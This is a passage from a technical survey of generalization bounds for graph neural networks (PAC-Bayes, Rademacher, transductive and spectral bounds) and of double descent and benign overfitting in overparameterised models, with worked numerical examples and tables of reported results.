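At a width of 128, the three width factors are about 268 million, 282 and 25. The advantage of PAC-Bayes over Rademacher is partly illusory, because the PAC-Bayes bound also contains the Euclidean norm of all the weights. For a 128 × 128 weight matrix, this norm can be up to √128 times the spectral norm. If the trained weights are near this maximum, the two bounds have the same dependence on width.

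The degree factor in the Rademacher bound is d^(2/L) times the one in the PAC-Bayes bound, so the ratio shrinks as the network gets deeper. With two layers, the PAC-Bayes bound has no degree factor and the Rademacher bound has a factor of d. With four layers on COLLAB, the factor is 5.4 million in the PAC-Bayes bound and 119 million in the Rademacher bound.

### Bound values on ten datasets

Liao and colleagues trained message-passing GNNs of width 128 on four real datasets, using 90% of the graphs for training, and repeated each run three times. They then computed both bounds from the final weights, including the constants. They report the natural logarithms of the bounds, which are converted back in the table. PROTEINS contains protein structures in two classes. In IMDB-B and IMDB-M, the nodes are actors, the links are shared films and the label is the genre.

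| Dataset | Training graphs | Maximum degree | Rademacher, 2 layers | PAC-Bayes, 2 layers | Rademacher, 4 layers | PAC-Bayes, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 1,002 | 25 | 130,000 | 4,700 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁹ |
| IMDB-M | 1,350 | 88 | 17 million | 4.2 million | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹² |
| IMDB-B | 900 | 135 | 35 million | 5.1 million | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 6.7 × 10¹² |
| COLLAB | 4,500 | 491 | 1.7 billion | 260 million | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

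The PAC-Bayes bound is smaller than the Rademacher bound throughout the table, but even its lowest value would fall to 1 only with about 22 billion proteins. On COLLAB, the VC bound is about 2 billion before constants at any depth, and the PAC-Bayes bound for four layers is over 100 million times larger. So here, as with the convolutional network VGG-19, a bound that uses the trained weights gives a worse guarantee than one that ignores them.

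The other six datasets each have 200 random graphs of 100 nodes, and Liao and colleagues gave every graph a random label. Four of the datasets use one link probability for all pairs of nodes, from 0.1 to 0.7, and two have communities. Since the labels are random, any network is wrong on half of all new graphs on average, so differences in the bounds between these datasets don't reflect differences in test error. For networks with eight layers, the PAC-Bayes bound rises from 2 × 10²⁰ on the sparsest of the four datasets without communities to 6 × 10²³ on the densest. With two layers, where it has no degree factor, it falls from 4.8 million to 2.4 million over the same four datasets, while the Rademacher bound rises from 35 million to 93 million.

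Liao and colleagues write that the advantage of their PAC-Bayes bound over the Rademacher bound grows with depth in most cases. This is true of the difference between the bounds, which both become enormous, but their ratio shrinks. On the sparsest random graphs, the Rademacher bound is 7.3 times the PAC-Bayes bound with two layers, 2.5 times with four and 1.3 times with six. With eight layers, the PAC-Bayes bound is slightly larger, as the factor d^(2/L) would suggest.

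Neither bound would explode with depth if dC were below 1, because the geometric series would level off. On COLLAB, this would require the spectral norm of W₂ to be below about 1/492. Liao and colleagues call both bounds vacuous and give several reasons. They describe their noise analysis as a worst case, suspect that training produces a non-Gaussian distribution of weights, and note that they do not account for the optimiser.

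### Replacing the degree with the spectral norm

Ju, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, replace the maximum degree with the spectral norm of the diffusion matrix S. They point to the star graph, where the quantity in Liao and colleagues' proof is far larger than the spectral norm.

Suppose a star has one hub and 491 outer nodes, and every node has the feature 1. After one round of GCN averaging, the hub's value is 15.7, close to the limit of √492 ≈ 22.2 in Liao and colleagues' proof. But the outer nodes' values fall to 0.53, so the hub's value drops to 8.4 after the second round. It is 12.0 after the third, when the proof's limit is (√492)³ ≈ 10,900. The readout then averages all 492 nodes' values to give 0.67.

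This happens because the spectral norm of the normalised S is at most 1, so averaging never increases the combined length of all the node representations. The hub's representation can grow only if those of other nodes shrink. Ju and colleagues' bound for a GCN therefore has no factor for the degree, regardless of the number of layers.

The gain is smaller for GNNs that sum neighbours' messages without normalisation, where S is the adjacency matrix. Its spectral norm lies between the square root of the maximum degree, as in a star, and the maximum degree, as in a complete graph. The bound contains this norm raised to the power L − 1. One COLLAB graph has about 80,000 links, counting both directions, and at most 492 nodes, so its average degree is at least 163. The spectral norm is at least the average degree, so the factor for a four-layer network is at least 163³, or 4.3 million. This is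 smaller than 119 million but still far too large for a useful bound.

Ju and colleagues calculated their bound for networks with two, four and six layers on IMDB-B, IMDB-M and COLLAB, and it was always smaller than the two older bounds. However, their theorem requires activation functions with smooth derivatives, such as tanh, and these networks used ReLU. Their bound also contains the spectral norm of the whole feature matrix instead of the length of one node's features. For a graph with n nodes, the spectral norm can be up to √n times larger.

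### A lower bound from one repeated graph

Ju and colleagues also prove that the power of the spectral norm is unavoidable in the worst case. Their example uses a linear GNN on a complete graph with self-loops. For any given weights, they choose the node features that the weights amplify most. Every example in the dataset has this same graph and features, with a label chosen by a fair coin flip. The network's output is proportional to n^(L−1) times the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices. With probability at least 0.1, the generalisation gap is at least a constant times the size of this output divided by √m.

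The theorem concerns the generalisation gap in logistic loss, which has no upper limit. With 492 nodes, four layers and weights of norm 1, the output is on the order of 100 million. If 51% of the training labels happen to be positive instead of 50%, the average logistic loss shifts by roughly a million, but the error rate changes by one percentage point. The example shows that any bound on this loss that covers every distribution must contain the spectral norm. It does not show that the error rate of a trained GNN has to grow with that norm, and Ju and colleagues found that the real gap grew more slowly with depth than the theorem suggests.

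### Curvature: what is guaranteed and what is measured

The proof of Ju and colleagues' bound has an intermediate result that is much closer to the observed gaps. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures how sharply the loss curves. Noise with variance σ² on every weight raises the average loss by about σ²/2 times the trace. A small σ avoids this rise but increases the KL term, and the best compromise gives

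R(f) ≤ (1 + ε) R̂(f) + (1 + ε) Σᵢ sqrt( K · Tᵢ · qᵢ² / m ) + O( ln(1/δ) / m^(3/4) )

Here ε is a small positive number, K is the largest possible loss, and qᵢ is an upper bound on the norm of layer i's weights. Tᵢ is the largest trace for layer i on any graph the distribution can produce.

Ju and colleagues computed a measure from the Hessian traces of trained GNNs and compared it with the observed generalisation gaps. The two had the same scale and followed the same trend with depth, while a uniform convergence bound for the same networks was orders of magnitude larger. Ju and colleagues describe the Hessian bound as non-vacuous on this evidence.

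That description fits the measurement better than the theorem. The theorem needs the largest trace over an unknown distribution, which nobody can determine from a sample of graphs. Its last term also hides constants, and in the proof one of them contains h², where h is the width. For a width of 128 and m = 4,500 graphs, h²/m^(3/4) is already about 30 before the other constants. The measure therefore describes trained GNNs well, as some sharpness measures do for convolutional networks, but it does not guarantee their test error.

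To remove the Hessian from the intermediate result, Ju and colleagues bound the trace by the squared norms of the features, of S to the power L − 1, and of all the weight matrices. This second part of the proof loosens the bound the most, because it replaces the curvature at the trained weights with the greatest curvature that any weights of the same size could have. Ju and colleagues call this worst-case bound vacuous for deep networks.

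Curvature may still matter for generalisation. Ju and colleagues designed a training algorithm that averages the loss over several noisy copies of the weights, which penalises the trace of the loss Hessian. They used it to fine-tune a pretrained five-layer GNN on five sets of molecules, and compared it with early stopping, weight decay, dropout and two other methods. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. On ClinTox, with 1,478 molecules, the new method scored 80.2%, against 78.8% for the best alternative and 68.3% for early stopping. On the other four datasets it beat the best alternative by 0.4 to 0.9 points. On BACE, with 1,513 molecules, it also reduced the trace and the gap between training and test loss, most clearly when only 600 molecules were available for training. The experiment supports the link between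 curvature and the gap, but a regulariser can help even if the bound that inspired it is loose.

### Later bounds

Later work has mostly reduced the factor that depends on the graph. Vasileiou and colleagues list two further PAC-Bayes analyses that avoid the exponential dependence on the maximum degree. One of these, by Sun and Lin, gives a bound for message-passing GNNs with one fewer power of the spectral norm than Ju and colleagues' bound, which is a factor of 163 when the norm is 163. These refinements keep the product of the weight norms, so at best they make the bounds for GNNs as tight as the norm bounds for ordinary networks, which are also vacuous.

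A bound can fall below 1 if it makes assumptions about how the graphs arise. In *Generalization Bounds for Message Passing Networks on Mixture of Graphons* (2024), Maskey and colleagues extend their earlier analysis of random graph models to allow sparse graphs, noise and links that are present or absent at random. They assume that each graph comes from one of a finite number of smooth graphons, which are functions that give the probability of a link between any two kinds of node. Like the earlier bound, theirs shrinks as the graphs get larger, and in some simple settings it is below 1.

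This suggests that a GNN can generalise even if it is complex relative to the number of training graphs, as long as each graph is large enough to identify the graphon that produced it. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of smooth graphons may not describe the variety of real datasets. Their proof also covers only GNNs in which each node averages its neighbours' messages or takes a normalised sum of them. GNNs that take the maximum would need a different proof.

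## Rademacher bounds for labelling the nodes of one graph

Bounds for classifying whole graphs count each labelled graph as one example. Labelling the papers in a single citation network would then give only one example, so theorists count labelled nodes instead. However, linked nodes share much of their input and so are not independent. Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*, criticise earlier analyses for often assuming independence anyway. Verma and Zhang (2019), for example, split the graph into neighbourhoods and treated them as independent samples. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that these neighbourhoods may not be independent in a densely connected graph.

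The transductive setting does not need the assumption that nodes are independent samples, because only the choice of the m labelled nodes is random. Training can use the features and edges of the test nodes without invalidating the bound, because the hypothesis class can depend on anything fixed before the labelled nodes are chosen.

The errors on labelled and unlabelled nodes are still dependent. Suppose a fixed classifier is wrong on 270 of the 2,708 papers in Cora. If 20 of those errors are among the 140 labelled papers, the other 250 are among the 2,568 unlabelled ones. The bound compares the two groups, so it contains both of their sizes, m and n − m.

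### Random signs on some of the nodes

Ran El-Yaniv and Dmitry Pechyony adapted Rademacher complexity to this setting in 2007. Each node i gets a random number σᵢ, which is +1 with probability p, −1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The transductive Rademacher complexity of a class F is

TRC(F) = (1/m + 1/(n − m)) · E_σ [ max over f in F of Σᵢ σᵢ f(i) ]

where the sum runs over all n nodes, labelled or not. Their bound uses p = m(n − m)/n². On Cora with 140 labels, p is 0.049, so about 266 papers get a random sign and the rest get 0.

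A class with a single function still has complexity 0, but a class that can label the nodes in every possible way now has complexity 2. A GCN's complexity can be lower than 2 because averaging over neighbours makes it hard to give linked nodes unrelated labels.

### The bound for a GCN

Esser and colleagues bound this complexity for a GCN with L layers and d input features. They assume that the absolute values of each layer's biases sum to at most β, and that the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix sum to at most ω. For an activation with a slope of at most 1, such as ReLU, their Theorem 1 states

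TRC ≤ 2β · n²/(m(n − m)) · Σₖ (2ω‖S‖∞)ᵏ + ω √(2/d) · (2ω‖S‖∞)ᴸ · ‖SX‖ · √(ln n)

where k runs from 0 to L − 1. The graph enters through two quantities. The first, ‖S‖∞, is the largest row sum of the diffusion matrix, and it limits how much one round of message passing can increase a node's value. With the usual normalised S, it is 1 if every node has the same number of neighbours and 15.7 in the star with 491 outer nodes.

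The second quantity, ‖SX‖, is the length of the longest column of SX, the features after one round of averaging. In the three-node chain with features 3, 0 and 6, the same S reduces the column's length from 6.7 to 5.0. Averaging shortens a column most when the feature differs between neighbours, so ‖SX‖ measures how well the features agree with the links. Esser and colleagues describe their bound as the first to use this relation between features and links explicitly.

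The proof removes one layer at a time. Mixing over neighbours multiplies the complexity by at most ‖S‖∞, and the weights multiply it by at most 2ω, where the 2 allows for negative weights. The bias adds a separate term. After L rounds only linear functions of SX remain, and the largest Euclidean norm of any column of SX limits how well they can match random signs.

El-Yaniv and Pechyony's theorem then turns the complexity into a bound on the gap between the error on the unlabelled nodes and the error on the labelled ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

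gap ≤ TRC + 5.05 · n √(min(m, n − m)) / (m(n − m)) + 0.8 · √( n ln(1/δ) / (m(n − m)) )

### What the bound comes to on Cora

For the two-class version of Cora, with 140 labels and δ = 0.05, the last two terms are 0.45 and 0.12. They do not depend on the network, so even for a network that can compute only one function, the bound is at least 0.57, which is worse than guessing.

The bias term is larger still. Its factor n²/(m(n − m)) is 20.4, so if β is only 0.05, one layer's bias adds 2.04. The table gives the same quantities for Esser and colleagues' two default settings, 271 labels on Cora and 100 labels on a random graph of 500 nodes. They report that β was about 0.1 in their trained networks.

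| Part of the bound | Cora, 140 labels | Cora, 271 labels | Random graph, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms that ignore the network | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Bias of one layer, β = 0.05 | 2.04 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| Bias of one layer, β = 0.1 | 4.08 | 2.22 | 1.25 |

The bound is vacuous in all three settings at β = 0.1, even before adding the term that contains ‖SX‖. More labels would not help much, because the factor n²/(m(n − m)) is at least 4, which makes the bias term at least 8β for a graph of any size.

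The bias term is large because of the proof, not the network. A layer adds the same bias to every node, so how well the bias can match random signs depends only on their sum. On Cora, this sum is typically about 16 in magnitude, but the proof replaces it with 2n, or 5,416. Using the sum itself would reduce the bias term from 2.04 to about 0.006.

The 0.57 is harder to remove. For one classifier chosen in advance, 140 random labels are enough to estimate its error to within about 0.1, so most of the 0.57 comes from El-Yaniv and Pechyony's general method. Esser and colleagues acknowledge that these terms can exceed 1 on their own, and call for better transductive bounds.

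### Trends in normalisation, alignment and residual connections

Because the values were out of range, Esser and colleagues could compare only trends. They rescaled the theoretical curves by a factor of 25 or 30 to plot them beside the measured errors.

Unlike the VC bound for GCNs, this bound reflects the benefit of normalisation. If S is the adjacency matrix plus self-loops, ‖S‖∞ is one more than the largest number of neighbours. With the usual normalisation, ‖S‖∞ is at most of order √(largest degree / smallest degree). On the paper's default random graph, where a typical node has 52 neighbours, normalisation reduces the factor for each layer from about 70 to little more than 1.

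Esser and colleagues used a variant of the contextual stochastic block model, in which the links and the features can follow different communities, to study how the graph and features interact. If yᵢ = ±1 is node i's community in the graph and zᵢ = ±1 is its community in the features, the alignment is Γ = |Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ|. It equals n when the two divisions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The default graph has link probabilities of 0.2 within communities and 0.01 between them. Ignoring noise, a feature column has length 22 before averaging, in units of the largest entry of μ. Averaging reduces it to about 20 at full alignment and 0.3 at zero alignment. The complexity therefore rises with alignment.

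Theorem 2 of the paper uses this to bound the expected complexity for such random graphs, but its formula is much looser than the direct calculation. At full alignment the formula gives about 205,000 and the direct calculation gives 20, partly because the formula drops a square root that appears in an earlier one.

Theorem 3 covers residual connections, which mix a share α of the original features back into every layer. If β equals the largest row sum of X, the bound falls as α rises. On Cora with 140 labels, if each paper's features sum to 1, the leading term is about 33 for α = 0.2 and 20 for α = 0.5, before counting growth with depth. The bound therefore orders networks by α, but it is many times larger than their actual errors.

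In the experiments, Esser and colleagues trained GCNs with 16 hidden units and averaged the results over five random initialisations:

| Change | Random graphs | Cora | Measured generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Γ from 0 to n | noise added to the features | rose with alignment, as predicted |
| Size of the graph | 200 to 2,000 nodes | subgraphs of 1,354 to 2,708 papers | stayed roughly constant |
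| Share of nodes with labels | 1% to 5% | 5% to 30% | fell sharply, then levelled off |
| Residual share α | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.5 | followed the predicted order |

The theorem limits the gap between test and training error, which is also small when a network fits nothing, so the first row doesn't show that a graph that agrees with the features is harmful. Esser and colleagues suggest that poor alignment may prevent overfitting. When the graph and features disagree, averaging cancels most of the information in the features, so the network has less to overfit with and also less to learn from.

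### How much the trends explain

Esser and colleagues conclude that learning theory can "sometimes" explain how GNNs generalise, given the right complexity measure and assumptions about the data. But *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* (2022) argues that such bounds are vacuous and miss behaviour such as double descent.

The objection is right about the size of the bounds. In the experiment on the share of labels, the random graph had between 5 and 25 labelled nodes, so the terms that don't depend on the network fell from 2.9 to 1.3 as labels were added. A bound above 1 can still predict trends, but some trends in the table are better evidence than others. Almost any bound falls steeply and then levels off as labels are added, because it contains 1/√m. The alignment result is stronger evidence, because a bound must depend on both the graph and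 the features to predict it.

The trends also depend on choices outside the theory. The theoretical curves use fixed limits of 0.1 for β and ω, although both change during training. Esser and colleagues used a different learning rate for each of the three experiments on random graphs, and they say a trend may be less obvious at other learning rates.

The bound and the measured error differ most clearly in how they change with depth. The bound contains (2ω‖S‖∞)ᴸ, which grows exponentially if 2ω‖S‖∞ is above 1, while the measured error rose over the first three layers and then began to level off. The networks had at most four layers, so the evidence for levelling off comes only from the fourth. Esser and colleagues expected the levelling off because the measured errors are bounded, and they attribute the exponential term to their layer-by-layer proof. The exponential growth also depends on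 the weights, since with ω = 0.1 it occurs only if ‖S‖∞ is above 5. On their default random graph, ‖S‖∞ is close to 1.

Ayday and colleagues, who include Esser's co-author Debarghya Ghoshdastidar, later restated the theorem and called bounds of this kind loose. Besides oversmoothing, they say, such bounds cannot explain why certain GNNs do well on homophilic graphs but not on heterophilic ones. Esser and colleagues' random graph model assumes p > q, so it covers only the homophilic case.

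### Bounds based on graph frequencies

*Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (Martirosyan, Malitesta and colleagues, 2026) removes the row sum of S from the bound. It writes the features as a combination of the eigenvectors of the normalised adjacency matrix. Some eigenvectors vary smoothly between linked nodes, and others switch sign across most links. One round of message passing multiplies the coefficient of each eigenvector by a number, which a spectral GNN computes with a learned polynomial.

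They also replace the random signs with Gaussian random numbers. Rotating a vector of independent Gaussian numbers does not change its distribution, so the complexity is the same whether we describe the outputs node by node or pattern by pattern. In the second description, each layer can amplify the features by at most the largest multiplier, which is 1 for a GCN whatever the node degrees.

Martirosyan and colleagues computed their bound and the earlier one by Esser and colleagues for GCNs with one to seven layers on Cora and on Chameleon, a heterophilic network of Wikipedia pages. At seven layers, the earlier bound was about 10¹⁴ and the new one about 10⁵. They call the earlier bound completely vacuous, but their own is also vacuous at this size.

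Suppose every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and every node's feature vector has length 1. On Cora with 140 labels, the complexity term in the bound is then 25.6 at any depth. The proof limits the length of the network's output vector but not its direction, so the result is nearly the same as for a class that can output every vector of that length. For GCNs without nonlinearities, a sharper theorem divides the term by √n, which gives 0.49. Adding the 0.57 that does not depend on the network brings the total to 1.06, which is just above 1, so the bound is still vacuous.

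The bound from Martirosyan and colleagues follows the measured gap between test and training loss fairly well. They trained two-layer networks with four kinds of polynomial of varying order. The correlation between the bound and the gap was 0.86 on Cora, 0.85 on a citation network of about 170,000 papers and 0.36 on Chameleon. With only the weight norms, it fell to −0.19 on Cora and −0.53 on Chameleon, so the positive correlation depends on the part of the bound that describes the graph and features. However, the points cluster by kind of polynomial, so a high correlation may mostly reflect differences between the four kinds. They say that their bounds explain trends and do not predict test accuracy.

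They also turned the bound into a training penalty on filters that amplify the strongest patterns in the features. With Chebyshev polynomials, the penalty reduced the gap on all four datasets and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, though only the largest accuracy gain was statistically significant. With ordinary powers, it reduced the gap on Cora from 0.75 to 0.63 but lowered accuracy by 3 points.

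### Counting edges and grouping nodes

Wang and colleagues argue that the older bounds capture the graph only indirectly, through summary quantities such as norms. Their Rademacher bound includes the number of "effective" edges, those the network uses to combine neighbours' information. They argue that extra edges make node representations smoother, which makes the training labels easier to fit and encourages overfitting, so they add a penalty that controls how many edges the network uses.

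This is the opposite of the trend in Esser and colleagues' analysis. Consider a graph in which every node has b neighbours and the only feature of each node is its identity. The columns of SX then have length 1/√(b + 1), so going from 3 neighbours to 15 halves ‖SX‖ and lowers the bound. Two valid upper bounds can move in opposite directions as edges are added, because neither has to follow the true gap. A trend in a loose bound is therefore weak evidence about the gap until someone measures the gap itself.

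Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris apply covering numbers to nodes. They measure the distance between two nodes by matching their trees of neighbours as well as possible and adding up the differences in features, and then sort the nodes into K groups with similar trees. For a loss between 0 and 1, their transductive bound on the gap contains the term

K · (1/√m + 1/√(n − m)) · sqrt( 2(2K + 1) ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ) )

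and two further terms, one for differences within a group and one for how much the predictions change when a labelled and an unlabelled node swap places. On Cora with 140 labels and δ = 0.05, the term above is 0.75 for two groups and 1.24 for three. With 100 groups, it would fall below 1 only with about 2.8 million labels. The same theorem covers link prediction, with pairs of nodes in place of single nodes.

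The factor K in front comes from an unnecessarily loose inequality for sampling without replacement. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for such samples, which suggests that a better proof could remove the factor. Even then, the bound would allow only about 30 groups on Cora, which has 2,708 papers with different words and citations.

Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris's other theorem concerns nodes from many separate graphs, where only nodes in the same graph may depend on each other. The bound grows with the square root of the largest number of training nodes taken from one graph. To test this, they trained networks on 120,000 nodes from two collections of artificial graphs, taking the nodes from either about 1,000 or about 10,000 graphs.

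| Dataset | Graphs used | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | 1,003 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| PATTERN | 11,200 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| CLUSTER | 1,017 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| CLUSTER | 9,600 | 1.57 | 1.51 |

If the nodes are spread evenly over the graphs, the theorem predicts that the wider sample reduces the gap about threefold. On PATTERN the gap fell sixfold, from 0.62 to 0.10. On CLUSTER it almost vanished, but mainly because the network no longer fitted its training nodes. Its test loss there was 1.51, only a little better than the 1.79 from giving all six classes equal probability.

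## Double descent and harmless overfitting in overparameterised models

A bound based on the size of the hypothesis class never improves as a model gains parameters. Test error, however, often falls as a small model grows, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018).

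### Model size

Belkin and colleagues passed 10,000 MNIST digits through a first layer with fixed random weights to get N random features, then fitted a linear model to those features by least squares. When many weight vectors fitted the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As N grew, the test error fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest for the limiting model with infinitely many features.

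A network with one trained hidden layer gave a similar curve on 4,000 digits. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units, which matches the 40,000 numbers the network had to fit (ten outputs for each digit).

Every model beyond the peak has zero training error, so training error can't explain why the larger ones do better. Belkin and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger classes containing smoother functions that fit the same data. When they fitted ten points with random ReLU features, the norm of the weight vector fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

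Physicists had found the same pattern some thirty years earlier. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to 1989 experiments by Vallet and colleagues with minimum-norm linear classifiers on artificial data. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, for very large models of this type, the error falls as soon as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from 1. Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000. The support vector machine showed no peak in his experiments, so the peak depends on the learning rule as well as on the number of parameters.

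### Training time and sample size

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the double descent curve in modern networks. They trained 18-layer ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, with 15% of the training images randomly mislabelled. Test error peaked at the width where the networks could just fit the training set. Without the wrong labels, the peak flattened into a plateau. On CIFAR-100 and in translation Transformers, a peak appeared even without added label noise. Changes that made the training set harder to fit, such as more wrong labels, more images or random cropping, moved the peak towards larger networks.

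Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the labels and on how long training lasts. They hypothesise that increasing this complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise it when the two are about equal.

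The hypothesis predicts a double descent over training time, because longer training raises the complexity. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the test error of a large ResNet fell, rose and fell again during training. The test error of a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reproduces the double descent with a similar network.

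It also predicts that extra data can hurt by moving a model back towards the threshold. Some Transformers trained on 18,000 translation samples did worse than the same models trained on 4,000. The features are fixed for graph neural networks, so *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* varies the number of labelled nodes, which also moves the model relative to the threshold.

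Nakkiran and colleagues admit that the hypothesis is informal. They set the cut-off for "almost no training error" at 10% by rule of thumb, and they can't say in advance how wide the harmful region is. Most of the effects disappear if training stops at the best moment, although ResNets on CIFAR-100 still showed a peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. On large datasets, model size may be part of the reason, as Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly could take about a billion parameters, more than many image classifiers had.

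### An exact formula for linear regression

Linear regression shows the same peak, and there the error can be worked out exactly. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, assume that each label is y = β·x + noise. The noise has variance σ², the p features are independent with variance 1, and b² is the squared length of the true weight vector β. Let g = p/m be the number of parameters per training example. As p and m grow with g fixed, the test error of the minimum-norm solution, measured above the noise floor σ², tends to

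- σ² g/(1 − g) if g < 1
- b² (1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) if g > 1

Below the threshold g = 1, the least-squares solution is unique and all the error comes from noise in the labels. Near the threshold, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions, so the model needs very large weights in those directions to fit the noise. New inputs do vary there, so the error grows sharply.

Beyond the threshold the error has two parts. The first arises because the minimum-norm solution lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. A random space of that size captures a fraction m/p of the squared length of β, so the model misses the remaining b²(1 − 1/g). The second, caused by label noise, shrinks as features are added, because the model can spread the correction for each noisy label over more weights. Suppose a single training label is off by 1. If the input has one feature, equal to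 0.1, its weight must change by 10 to fit the label. If the input has 100 features, each equal to +1 or −1, changing each weight by 0.01 is enough, and the typical error on a new input is only 0.1.

The table uses σ² = 1 and b² = 5. Its last column belongs to a variant explained below.

| Parameters per example, g | Error above the noise floor | Squared length of the weights | Error when features are missing |
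|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 28.4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

The formula also explains why more data can increase the error, an effect that *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies with the number of features fixed. With 1,000 features, increasing the number of examples from 500 to 900 lowers g from 2 to 1.11 and raises the error from 3.5 to 9.5. With 2,000 examples, the error falls to 1.

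### When the larger model wins

In the second column the smallest model is best. Beyond the threshold the error never drops below about 3.5, and as g grows it climbs back towards 5, the error from always predicting zero. The setting gives small models an unfair advantage because the observed features always account for the whole signal, however few there are.

Hastie and colleagues change this by hiding some of the features that affect the label, so each feature added to the model recovers part of the missing signal. In the last column of the table, the share of the signal still missing is (1 + g)^−1.5. The lowest error is now 4.9 below the threshold, at about g = 0.1, and 4.3 beyond it, at about g = 3.5. The second descent therefore reaches a lower error, though neither model is much better than predicting zero. If the missing share falls much faster, as (1 + g)^−5, the small model has the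 lower error again, 2.2 against 3.5.

A larger gain comes when the features are related. Suppose the label depends on 20 hidden variables, and every observed feature is a noisy measurement of some mixture of them. Extra features then help the model average out the measurement noise. Hastie and colleagues find that beyond the threshold the error falls steadily and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. This setting is closer to neural networks, whose hidden units are all functions of the same input.

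Even then, exact fitting is not always best. Ridge regression penalises the squared length of the weights, and with a well-chosen penalty it beats the minimum-norm solution at every g in both settings in the table. In the hidden-variable setting, the best penalty shrinks to zero once there are enough features.

### Why gradient descent finds the shortest solution

Gradient descent on the squared error reaches the minimum-norm solution without an explicit penalty on the norm when the weights start at zero. Each step adds to the weights a combination of the training inputs, with each input scaled in proportion to its current error. The weights therefore stay in the space spanned by the training inputs. Any two exact solutions differ by a vector perpendicular to every training input, so the one in that space is the shortest, by Pythagoras' theorem.

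For example, take one training input (3, 4) with label 25. The weight vectors that fit it exactly include (3, 4), of length 5, and (7, 1), of length about 7.1. Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves along the direction (3, 4) and stops at (3, 4). If it starts from (4, −3), it moves in the same direction and stops at (7, 1), so the solution depends on the starting point. The result also holds only if the steps are small enough for gradient descent to converge.

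The argument also applies to very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training, since these are almost linear in their weights. Hastie and colleagues caution that networks usually also learn their features, which their model leaves out.

### Why class-size bounds miss the second descent

A linear model with p + 1 features can compute everything that a model with p features can, by setting the last weight to zero. Its VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are therefore at least as large. Beyond the threshold the training error is zero, so the bound consists only of the complexity term, which never decreases as p grows. For linear classifiers on m points in general position, the Rademacher complexity reaches its maximum of 1 at p = m and stays there. Better constants would not make the bound follow a test error that falls as features are added.

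Such bounds can't locate the peak either. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the bounds don't depend on the true labels or the training procedure, both of which affect where the peak falls.

The squared length of the learned weights behaves more like the error. In the table, it peaks at the threshold and then falls. A bound could in principle use this, or it could reward compressible models. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that PAC-Bayes bounds can track the second descent because larger models may be more compressible.

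### Benign overfitting

With independent features of equal variance, fitting the noise adds a lot to the test error unless p is far larger than m, and at that size the model loses most of the signal. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule, which they call benign overfitting. The features must have a few high-variance directions, which carry the signal, and a great many low-variance directions, which absorb the noise.

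Suppose a model has 1,000 training examples, ten strong features with variance 1 and a million weak features with variance 0.0001. The true weight vector has length 1 and uses only the strong features, and the noise variance is 1. Each example's weak features have a squared length of about 100, but their inner product with another example's weak features is typically 0.1. The model can therefore correct the error on one example by multiplying that example's weak features by about a hundredth of the error and adding the result to the weights, with almost no effect on the other examples. On a new input, the 1,000 corrections add up to a random error of about 0.03, which contributes 0.001 to the squared error. The flipped-noise classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter works in much the same way.

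Two other effects raise the test error. The ten strong weights fit some of the noise, as they would in any regression, which adds about 0.01. The weak features also act like a ridge penalty and shrink the strong weights by about 9%, which adds another 0.01. The test error is then about 1.02, compared with 1 for the best possible rule and 2 for predicting zero, even though the training error is exactly zero.

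Bartlett and colleagues' theorem covers any pattern of variances. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions of the data, and define two effective ranks for the directions after the first k:

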